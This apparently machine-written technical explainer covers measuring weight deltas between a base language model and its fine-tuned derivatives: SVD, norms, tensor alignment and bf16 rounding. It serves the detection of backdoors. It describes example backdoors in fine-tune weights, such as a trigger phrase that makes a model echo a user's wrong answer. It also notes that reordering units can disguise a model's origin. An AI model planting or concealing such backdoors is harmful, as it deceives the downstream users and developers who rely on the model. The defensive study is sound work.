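# Metrics for comparing the weight matrices of a base model and its derivative

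## Weight matrices, deltas, and local versus diffuse change

A large language model is stored as a long list of matrices of numbers, called its weights. Some developers publish their weights, and other people train those models further and publish the results. Anyone can then subtract one version's matrices from the other's and measure the difference. The measures range from a single number for the overall size of the change to statistics that pick out one altered row among thousands. They use only the stored weights, so nobody has to run either model. People use them to check that a model descends from its stated base and to look for changes that the publisher did not declare.

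### What the matrices do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. A weight matrix W multiplies an input vector a to produce an output vector Wa. Row i of W determines the i-th number of the output, and column j holds the weights applied to the j-th number of the input.

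The embedding table comes first. It has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and that row is the vector with which the token enters the network. A stack of layers follows, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention passes information between tokens. It has four matrices: the query and key matrices settle how much one token draws on another, the value matrix produces what passes between them, and the output matrix maps the result back to the token's own vector. The MLP then works on each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a layer as

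h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾, with m⁽ˡ⁾ = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a⁽ˡ⁾ + h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ) ).

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's vector after layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. The MLP has two matrices, W_fc and W_proj, and many newer models add a third, the gate. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity and γ is a rescaling. Each layer only adds to the token's vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix feed directly into that sum, so *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examines only those two in every layer.

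### Checkpoints and how a derivative comes about

A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that holds all of a model's weights. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, developed the usual format, safetensors. It is now the repository's default, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. According to the format's docs.rs page, the file begins with a header that lists each matrix's name, number format, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. A program can therefore load one matrix by name from two checkpoints without loading the rest. Safetensors also lets people inspect an untrusted model's weights without running hidden code. Older checkpoints in Python's pickle format could run such code when loaded, which *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) gives as a main reason for the newer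 format.

A derivative is a model made from a published base model by further training, editing or merging. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which excludes models that share only architecture or code. Derivatives are very common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used them to build family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone.

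Developers make derivatives in several ways, and each leaves a different kind of mark on the weights.

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts all of them, step by step, to make the model better at a new set of examples. Nearly every weight ends up slightly different. If the examples are finished answers for the model to imitate, this is called supervised fine-tuning.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the rank of the weight change before training begins. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the base matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The new matrix is W₀ + BA. With d = k = 1,000 and r = 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers, whereas full fine-tuning would adjust a million. The developer can publish A and B as a small separate file, the LoRA adapter,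 or add BA into W₀ and publish the sum. The merged checkpoint has the same tensor names and shapes as the base, and the low rank of the change can be seen only by subtracting the base.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. It typically leaves a large part of the stored numbers exactly where they were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after this stage and found 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. (Rounding in the storage format accounts for part of that.)

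Direct editing changes the weights without training on examples. Meng and colleagues solve for the smallest change to a single MLP matrix that makes the model return a new fact, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris, and add it to the matrix. This change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Merging combines several derivatives of one base: the developer subtracts the base's weights from each derivative's, scales the differences, and adds their sum to the base.

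### Why subtract the weights

Downloaders usually rely on a model's publisher for information about its origin. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders can name the base model in a field on the model's page, and the site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized (lower-precision) copy. This information doesn't describe what the extra training added to the model, and the training data often stay private.

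Concern about backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, drives most of the research. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that third parties adapt and upload open models, which people who had no part in the training then build into products. This gives an attacker an opening. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests the wrong city. In some of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer repeats the user's mistake. When a user suggests Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, but if the trigger phrase precedes the question, it answers Quito.

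Testing is a poor way to find such a thing because the phrase is four tokens long and, with a vocabulary of 49,152, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases of that length. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a planted change that touched about 0.0002% of a model's parameters. The paper notes that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not establish benign behaviour, whereas a trusted checkpoint of the same model allows a direct measurement of the difference. Such a checkpoint is often available because the base is often public. Subtracting the weights gives the place and size of a change but does not show whether it is harmful.

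### The delta and its singular value decomposition

Let W be a matrix in the base model and W′ the matching matrix in the derivative. The delta is the difference, entry by entry:

ΔW = W′ − W.

For any input vector a, the two matrices give outputs that differ by W′a − Wa = ΔW·a. As Zhong and Raghunathan stress, the delta therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two matrices' responses to the same input. (Deeper in the network the inputs differ too, since earlier layers have also changed.)

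A delta with millions of entries is hard to look at directly, and the usual tool for taking it apart is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The product uvᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. A matrix of this form has rank one. The strengths σ are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and the u's and v's are the singular vectors. The output of a piece σuvᵀ depends only on the part of the input that lies along v, and it always points along u.

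Two-by-two matrices are enough to show it:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base W | 0.50, −1.20 | 0.80, 0.30 |
| Derivative W′ | 0.52, −1.19 | 0.81, 0.32 |
| Delta ΔW | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| First piece, σ₁ = 0.03 | 0.015, 0.015 | 0.015, 0.015 |
| Second piece, σ₂ = 0.01 | 0.005, −0.005 | −0.005, 0.005 |

In the first piece, u₁ and v₁ are both (0.707, 0.707). In the second, u₂ and v₂ are both (0.707, −0.707). u and v coincide here only because this delta is symmetric. The two pieces add up to the delta exactly. An input of (1, 1) shifts the output by (0.03, 0.03), while the equally long input (1, −1) shifts it by only (0.01, −0.01). So the fine-tune changed the matrix's response three times as much along the first direction as along the second, which is hard to see from the delta's four entries.

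### Diffuse and local change

A diffuse change is a delta spread thinly over most entries of the matrix, with no row, column or direction containing much more than its share. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a nearly diffuse change. A local change is concentrated in a small part of the matrix, and "small part" can mean three different things.

A local change can mean a change to only a few entries of the weight matrix. Each entry links one component of the input to one component of the output, so such an edit alters only a few of these links.

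A local change can be confined to one row or one column. Changing a row alters one number of the output, for every input whose dot product with the change is nonzero. In the embedding table, each row belongs to a single token, so a row is a natural place for a trigger. Khilar cites a backdoor made by training only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens.

A change can also be local in the sense that it is confined to one singular direction. A delta σuvᵀ may change every entry of the matrix slightly and still act on a single input direction. The factual edits of Meng and colleagues have this form. The concentration is visible only in the SVD, not in the individual entries.

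These categories overlap in that a change to a single row is also a rank-one matrix, with only one nonzero entry in u. The dense rank-one change is the harder case because its u and v don't line up with any particular row or column.

Ordinary training can produce a delta with few nonzero entries or one with few singular directions, and neither property requires the other. A LoRA delta generally fills the whole matrix but has at most r nonzero singular values, so even an ordinary LoRA fine-tune is local in the singular-direction sense. Mukherjee and colleagues found roughly the reverse in reinforcement learning, where most of the delta's entries are zero but its rank is between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. Such a delta counts as diffuse, since 5% of a million entries is still 50,000.

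### A worked example

The metrics are easier to compare on a single example that can be worked out by hand. The base matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation 1. Real weights are usually much smaller, but only ratios matter here. In this example, ordinary fine-tuning adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.01 to every entry. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the norm of this added noise is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10.

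Now somebody plants a further change with a Frobenius norm of 1, a tenth of the norm of the fine-tuning noise. If the change moves n entries by the same amount s, its norm is s√n, so a norm of 1 fixes s once n is chosen. The change takes one of three forms:

| Form of the planted change | Entries moved | Shift of each entry | Shift ÷ fine-tuning noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One row | 1,000 | 0.0316 | 3.16 |
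| (b) Dense rank-one matrix | 1,000,000 | about 0.001 | about 0.1 |
| (c) Ten entries, in distinct rows and columns | 10 | 0.316 | 31.6 |

In form (b), the planted matrix is uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors whose entries are all about 0.0316 in size, some positive and some negative. The shifts in forms (a) and (c) can also be positive or negative. In each case, the inspector sees a delta equal to the noise plus the planted matrix, and does not know beforehand which form to look for or whether anything was planted.

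### Real deltas are less regular

The Gaussian noise in this example is a convenience. Actual fine-tuning departs from it in ways that make a planted change harder to spot.

Many entries do not change at all. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged in released models after supervised fine-tuning, and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3% to 60.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.5% to 85.7% after reinforcement learning, for a partly different set of models. The papers use different rounding tolerances, so their ranges are not strictly comparable, but in both, the unchanged share differs greatly between the two types of training and varies widely within each.

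The entries that change form patterns. Zhu and colleagues took five models trained by reinforcement learning from one base, with different data and algorithms, and mapped which weights changed in most of them. The changed weights formed bands of rows in the query, key and value matrices, and bands of columns in the attention output matrix. A row that has changed far more than its neighbours may therefore result from benign training. The amount of change also varies between matrices. Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning considerably altered the output head (the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores), while reinforcement learning seldom changed it.

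The deltas of separate fine-tunes are also related to one another. Khilar took two clean fine-tunes of the same base, with no planted behaviour in either, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each delta acted on it. The two rankings correlated at +0.78. Khilar suggests that fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same directions, which come from the base rather than from the new training. If this is right, a direction that stands out in a suspect model's delta may also stand out in the delta of every other derivative of that base, and an inspector cannot detect this by comparing the suspect's delta only with random noise.

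## Preparing two checkpoints for comparison

A few lines of code can compute the delta for a plain fine-tune that keeps its base's file layout. Other derivatives differ from their base in ways unrelated to training. For example, one file may store a matrix transposed or in another number format, and subtracting the matrices directly then gives a delta that looks like a large change to the model. An inspector has to remove these differences before computing any metrics.

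### Matching the tensors

The inspector pairs the tensors (stored arrays of numbers) that have the same name and shape in both files' headers and notes any unmatched tensors. These need separate inspection, because a derivative can contain extra weights that subtracting the paired tensors would miss.

Software libraries name the same matrix differently, so some pairs of checkpoints need a table that matches the names. Libraries also lay matrices out differently. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores most of its weight matrices transposed, with inputs as rows and outputs as columns. A shape check catches a missed transposition in a 768 × 3,072 matrix but not in a square one. A matrix and its transpose also have the same norm and singular values, so each file looks normal by itself. The error appears only in the delta, where two matrices of equal norm with unrelated entries differ by √2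 times that norm, or about 141% of it.

GPT-2 also combines the query, key and value matrices into one, which the inspector has to split along its output side before comparing it with three separate matrices. How to split it depends on the model. GPT-2 stores all the queries first, then all the keys, then all the values. GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, instead groups the three parts by attention head (one of the units that compute a layer's attention in parallel). Both layouts have the same shape, so the shape doesn't show which split is correct.

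Many smaller models use one table as both the embedding table and the output head, and their files may contain it only once. If the derivative's file has a separate output head, that head should be compared with the base's embedding table. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, avoided the problem by freezing the shared table during training and measuring only attention and MLP matrices. That suits a study of rank, but a search for backdoors has to include the embedding table.

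Developers often add tokens to the derivative, such as the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so its embedding table has more rows than the base's. The inspector checks that both vocabularies give each shared token the same number, then compares the rows that both tables share and lists the new rows separately. Some of the new rows may be padding, because developers often round the table's size up for speed.

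A LoRA adapter's delta is (α/r)·BA, where B and A are its two factors, r is the rank, and α is a constant in the adapter's configuration file. With α = 16 and r = 8, omitting the scale α/r gives a delta half its real size. The product needs no subtraction and has no rounding error from storage, so it is the cleanest delta available. Adapter files can also include complete replacement tensors, often the embedding table, whose deltas require subtracting the base tensors. To compare an adapter with merged checkpoints, the inspector should merge it into the base and round the result, since the published merges were rounded the same way.

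The base must also be the right revision. Altaf found that the parent of one model in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family exists only as a side branch of the base model's repository.

### Reordered hidden units

Two files can agree in every name and shape and still list a layer's hidden units in a different order. In the MLP, each row of W_fc feeds one hidden unit, and the matching column of W_proj carries that unit's output onward. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

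W_proj Pᵀ σ( P W_fc x ) = W_proj σ( W_fc x ),

because σ acts on each unit separately and Pᵀ undoes P. The model behaves exactly as before, but most entries of both matrices have moved.

Swapping the rows of the two-by-two matrix from the previous section gives a delta with rows (0.30, 1.50) and (−0.30, −1.50). This delta has a norm of 2.16, compared with 1.56 for the matrix itself and 0.03 for the real fine-tuning delta.

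Reordering the units preserves some properties of each weight matrix, including its Frobenius norm and singular values. If W_fc = UΣVᵀ, applying a permutation matrix P to its rows gives (PU)ΣVᵀ, which keeps the input directions in V but permutes the entries of the output directions in U. In W_proj, the output directions are kept and the entries of the input directions are permuted. An inspector who suspects reordering can therefore compare the preserved quantities directly, but must realign the units before subtracting the matrices. The usual method matches each row of the derivative's W_fc, one to one, with the base row it most resembles, then applies the same order to the columns of W_proj and the rows of the gate matrix, if there is one. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each row very little, so in a normal derivative every row matches the base row in the same position.

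Zhu and colleagues also shuffled a model's attention heads without changing its function, then rotated the value matrix within each head and undid the rotation in the output matrix. The rotation is harder to reverse than the shuffling because it mixes the entries, so matching rows no longer works and the inspector has to solve for the rotation. It also leaves the singular values unchanged.

Training alone doesn't reorder units, but conversion software sometimes does. For example, the script that converts Meta's original Llama files to the Hugging Face layout rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices. Someone could also reorder units to hide a model's origin.

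### One number format

Developers usually train with weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits, and publish in a 16-bit format. The common ones are bf16, which has 8 significant bits, and fp16, which has 11 but covers a narrower range of values. One file can mix formats, so the inspector should check each tensor's format in the header. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) reports that one popular training library's default settings keep 96.6 million of a robot-control model's 99.9 million trainable weights in bf16 and the other 3.3 million in fp32.

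Converting an fp32 base model to bf16 changes nearly every entry by a rounding error, even with no training. The norm of these errors is about 0.15% of the matrix's norm. That is large enough to matter, since Altaf measured two released updates whose size was only 0.3% and 0.4% of the base.

The remedy is to round the fp32 file to bf16 with the same round-to-nearest rule, load both files as fp32 (which changes no values), and subtract. The untrained copy then gives a delta of exactly zero. The exception is when the base is in bf16, the derivative is in fp32, and training started from the stored base. In that case, direct subtraction gives the true delta, and rounding would lose information.

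### How bf16 loses small changes

A bf16 number has a sign, an exponent and seven stored bits for the digits, which allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the weight, from 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. For a weight w, the gap is always between |w|/256 and |w|/128. Rounding to the nearest value returns the old weight whenever the change is smaller than half a gap. Singh calculates that a change below |w|/512 always disappears and one above |w|/256 always alters the stored value, while the effect of a change between these limits depends on the weight. The usual rule of thumb puts the threshold at |w|/256.

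Take a weight of 0.01, which bf16 stores as 0.01001. The gap there is 0.000061, so a change must exceed about 0.00003. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and Adam, the standard training algorithm, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. What happens next depends on whether the trainer keeps an fp32 master copy of the weights and rounds only a working copy:

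| Steps, all in one direction | Intended change | Stored change, with fp32 master copy | Stored change, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000030 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.000033 | 0.000061 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.000300 | 0.000305 | 0 |

The master copy lets small changes add up until the stored value jumps by a whole gap, whereas without it every step starts from the old value and the weight never moves. Rounding can also exaggerate a change, as it does at the eleventh step, by nearly a factor of two.

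Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found median weight magnitudes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models. During reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight needs 50 to 200 steps to cross a rounding boundary. Many weights do cross one over a whole run, so far fewer weights are unchanged between the base and finished models than between consecutive steps.

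Rounding also affects planted changes. In the previous section's worked example, the weights have standard deviation 1 and the dense rank-one change shifts each entry by about 0.001. If an attacker adds this change directly to a bf16 base, the roughly 62% of weights with magnitude 0.5 or more round back to their old values. If the attacker adds it in fp32 together with the fine-tuning noise, it survives rounding on average, because the noise pushes many entries across a rounding boundary and the planted shift changes how many cross in each direction. The ten-entry change is far above the rounding threshold in both cases.

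### The share of unchanged weights

The share of unchanged weights is the number of entries with the same stored value in both checkpoints, divided by the number of all entries. For two bf16 files the natural test is whether the bits are identical. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalent: an entry counts as unchanged if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|).

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical values pass.

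Mukherjee and colleagues had instead counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. In bf16, neighbouring values below about 0.002 are closer together than this, so the fixed tolerance misses real changes in small weights, which are the ones that change most easily. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which is 134 bf16 steps but still counts as unchanged. They add that a fixed tolerance can also count very large weights as changed when they are not, though this can't happen when both files are already in bf16.

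The size of the error varies from model to model, as the appendix of Mukherjee and colleagues shows. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to bitwise equality, the shares fall:

| Model after reinforcement learning or preference training | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu-3-70B (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
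| Math-Shepherd-7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The ranges from Zhu and colleagues in the previous section come from the stricter test. The range for supervised fine-tuning is based on only three models. The lowest figure for reinforcement learning, 36%, comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after an unusually long training run on mixed data, and the highest, 92%, comes from a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

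Researchers disagree about why so many weights do not change. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, list several earlier explanations, including training on text close to what the model already writes, the structure of the base's weights, the choice of optimizer and limited number precision. Precision clearly plays a large part, since most of the unchanged weights did change when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. But rounding alone does not explain why separate runs from one base change the same bands of rows and columns.

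A simple calculation shows how far the size of the update accounts for the count. Take a bf16 matrix with Gaussian entries, add independent Gaussian noise in fp32, round the result, and work out how many entries come back unchanged. Here is that prediction beside what Altaf measured in released models:

| Update | Size relative to base | Unchanged, calculated | Unchanged, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
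| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 15% | 14.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 39% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 47% | 51.6% |

The observed and calculated shares agree closely, so in these models a large share of unchanged weights mostly means a small update and is weak evidence about the type of training. A share well above the calculated one is more informative because the change then occupies fewer entries than a diffuse change of the same size would. Either a small local edit or training without an fp32 master copy can cause this.

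*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) separates the effect of storage from that of training. Two re-runs of the published recipe for OLMo 2 1B's preference training, with fp32 master weights, left 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights identical to the starting point after rounding to bf16, compared with 47.9% in the released model. (Altaf's lower figure for this stage covers only the attention and MLP matrices.) When Shiromani trained a small Qwen model without master weights, 99% of the weights could never move at the lowest learning rate, and 36% to 46% still could not at a rate one hundred times higher.

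Altaf ran into the same problem. The first fine-tunes kept the weights in bf16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed, so the measured delta was an artefact of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged. Others may not notice the problem, because the training loss still falls. Singh found default or documented recipes without a higher-precision master copy of the weights in 9 of 12 open codebases for robot models. In 40 published fine-tunes of one such model, a median of 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the base, compared with 0.1% for a model trained from scratch.

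These deltas are uneven because only small weights can change, and this affects every later metric. A row of the base with small entries will show more change than a row with larger entries, even if the training updates to both were equally large. The exact zeros also raise the kurtosis of the delta's entries.

The share of weights that changed is not comparable between files in different formats. The rounding threshold of fp16 is one eighth that of bf16, and in *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) the first iteration of reinforcement learning changed 9.21% of the weights in fp16 and 1.16% in bf16. The paper recommends stochastic rounding, which randomly rounds to the representable value above or below, with the nearer one more likely. A checkpoint saved that way would show changes in weights that had moved by much less than half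 the gap between representable values.

### The rounding floor

The unchanged share measures how many entries of the delta rounding erased, but not how much of the remaining delta is real. To estimate that, Altaf simulates the rounding error alone by drawing a random error of up to half a gap for every weight, separately for each checkpoint. The largest singular value of the difference between the two error matrices is the rounding floor. Rounding can't raise any singular value of the delta by more than this amount, so a direction whose singular value exceeds the floor must contain some real change.

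For nine of the released pairs that Altaf examined, between 91% and 100% of the delta's singular values are above the floor, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78% are. For the preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2 1B, only 13% and 3% are, so most of the directions counted in those two deltas are probably rounding noise. The few strongest directions are still usable.

The simulation overstates the noise when weights hardly move, because the two rounding errors are then nearly the same and cancel. This cancellation is also why so many entries are exactly zero. A direction below the noise floor may therefore still be real, so Altaf reports the share of exact zeros beside the floor. In these models, the same three updates are doubtful by both measures.

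### Quantized derivatives

Many published derivatives are copies quantized to eight bits or fewer per weight. Miahi and Belilovsky extend the bf16 arithmetic to such formats. They estimate that a change to a weight registers only above about |w|/16 in a common 8-bit format, and only above about |w|/4 in a 4-bit one. These figures are projections rather than measurements. They imply that a weight of 0.01 would have to change by about 0.0025 to register in four bits.

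Subtracting a full-precision base from a quantized derivative gives mostly quantization error. The best option is to find the derivative's unquantized original. If that isn't available, the inspector can quantize the base with the same method and settings and compare the two results, though some methods tune their settings on sample text that the publisher may not have released. Converting between formats can also undo training. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports that exporting ternary models, whose weights take only three values, through bf16 can reverse most of the changes made by training at a low learning rate. The published file may then be much closer to the base than the trained model was.

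## Frobenius and spectral norms of the delta

When two checkpoints have matching weight matrices and the same number format, we can measure the size of each delta. The Frobenius norm measures the total change across the matrix, and the spectral norm gives the change along the direction where it is largest. The change is spread across many directions if the Frobenius norm is much larger than the spectral norm, and mostly confined to a few if the two are close.

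### The two norms

For a delta with m rows and n columns, the Frobenius norm is

‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all squared entries) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The two forms agree because the SVD only rotates the inputs and outputs, and rotations preserve the sum of squares. The spectral norm ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁.

Both norms measure how far the delta shifts a layer's output. For an input of length 1, the shift is never longer than ‖ΔW‖₂, and it reaches that length when the input lies along v₁. For an input of length 1 in a random direction, the squared length of the shift averages ‖ΔW‖_F²/n. The two-by-two delta from the first section has singular values 0.03 and 0.01, so its spectral norm is 0.03 and its Frobenius norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0001) = 0.0316.

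If the delta has rank r, then

‖ΔW‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √r · ‖ΔW‖₂.

The norms are equal when the delta has a single direction, and they differ by the full factor √r when all r directions are equally strong. Squaring the ratio gives the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂². Rudelson and Vershynin introduced it as the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices* to describe how small a random sample of a matrix can be and still approximate the whole. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) explains that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and varies continuously with the matrix. Ordinary rank is not continuous, so adding a trace of rounding noise to a rank-one delta gives it full rank, while its stable rank stays almost exactly 1. The two-by-two delta has a stable rank of 0.001/0.0009 = 1.11.

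### Choosing a denominator

The Frobenius norm of the delta is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually divided by the norm of the base matrix to give the relative Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F. In the worked example, the base matrix has norm 1,000 and the fine-tuning noise has norm 10, so the relative norm is 1%.

The relative spectral norm, ‖ΔW‖₂ / ‖W‖₂, divides by the largest singular value of the base matrix. Trained matrices often have a few very large singular values, so this denominator can depend on a direction unrelated to the change. The relative spectral norm equals the relative Frobenius norm times √(stable rank of W ÷ stable rank of ΔW). With the average stable ranks that Altaf measured after instruction training, this factor is about 1.4 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 2.4 for SmolLM2-360M, two small open models.

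Papers also differ in how they combine matrices. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) computes the ratio for every tensor in a layer and averages the results, so a small tensor counts as much as a large one. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) adds up the squared changes over the whole layer and divides once, so every weight counts equally. If a 128 × 896 key matrix changes by 10% and a 4,864 × 896 MLP matrix with entries of similar size changes by 1%, the average is 5.5% and the pooled figure is 1.9%.

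This may be why published delta sizes for the same pair of models disagree. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and its instruct version, Wang reports 4.5% and Altaf 7.8%. Wang's average includes the normalization weights, which Altaf leaves out. An average also hides how much the most altered matrix changed. In three of Wang's models, the largest ratio for any one tensor was 1.6 to 2.6 times the mean.

Scaling a norm by the matrix's dimensions, instead of dividing by the base's norm, makes matrices of different shapes comparable. ‖ΔW‖_F / √(mn) is the root-mean-square change per entry, 0.01 in the worked example. For the spectral norm, *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) concludes that, as networks get larger, the norm of an update should grow like √(outputs/inputs), rather than following the usual rules based on Frobenius norm or entry size. An input vector with n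 entries of size 1 has length √n, so the delta shifts the output's m entries by a root-mean-square amount of at most ‖ΔW‖₂ · √(n/m).

The relative norm of the delta can change under a rescaling that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, whichever denominator is used. Before each attention block, a transformer multiplies every component of the token's vector by a stored normalization weight. Multiplying one of those weights by a constant and dividing the matching columns of the query, key and value matrices by the same constant does not change the output. Wang did this with random constants between 0.5 and 2, and the relative change in one layer's attention matrices rose from 0.4% to 8.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 2.1% to 15.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying each column by its normalization weight in both models before subtracting removes the effect.

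### Computing the spectral norm without a full SVD

The Frobenius norm takes one pass over the entries. The spectral norm seems to need an SVD, which is slow for thousands of large matrices, but power iteration finds the largest singular value alone. It relies on the identity ‖ΔW‖₂² = ‖ΔWᵀΔW‖₂. The steps are:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute ΔW·v. Its length is the current estimate of the norm.
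3. Multiply the result by ΔWᵀ, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the new v.

Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For the two-by-two delta, starting from v = (1, 0), the estimates are 0.0224, 0.0298 and 0.0300. No estimate can exceed the true norm, because the spectral norm is the length of the longest output the delta can produce from a vector of length 1.

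For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, fifty rounds of power iteration take about 1.7 billion multiplications, compared with well over 69 billion for the SVD. The iteration converges quickly when the largest singular value is much larger than the others. In pure noise the top singular values are nearly equal, so v keeps changing, but the estimated norm is still within about 1% of the true value after fifty rounds.

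A LoRA adapter is even easier, because the inspector can work with its two thin matrices instead of their product. The inspector factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where each Q has orthonormal columns. The singular values of BA are then those of the small r × r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ.

### How large real deltas are

The relative Frobenius norm of a fine-tune varies by a factor of thousands. At the low end, *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports a change of about 0.003% in two 120-billion-parameter models. Khilar's clean fine-tunes, trained on 171 capital-city questions, changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11%. Instruct models have been through much longer training:

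| Base and derivative | Relative Frobenius norm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two 120B models, narrow fine-tune | about 0.003% | *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* |
| Small model, capital-city questions | 0.06–0.11% | Khilar |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base to instruct | 0.6% | Wang |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base to instruct | 1.1% | Wang |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.5% | Wang |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 4.5% | Wang |
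| Gemma-2-2B, base to instruct | 4.9% | Wang |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base to instruct | 11.0% | Wang |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base to instruct | 15.6% | Wang |

Successive releases from one developer can differ as much as releases from different developers. Wang found that the figure fell from 14% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 to 0.6% for v0.3, and from 61% for the first Gemma 2B to 4.9% for the second. Llama hardly changed between Llama-2-7B (5.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data and recipes differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate a cause.

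Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains the base on a large new corpus, produces deltas in a different range. Wang measured 30% or more for the code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5. Altaf measured 89% and 92% for two of the code models and 156% for the mathematics model. The 156% exceeds the 141% that two unrelated matrices of equal norm would give. Since the mathematics model's weights still point partly in the same direction as the base's, their norm must have grown.

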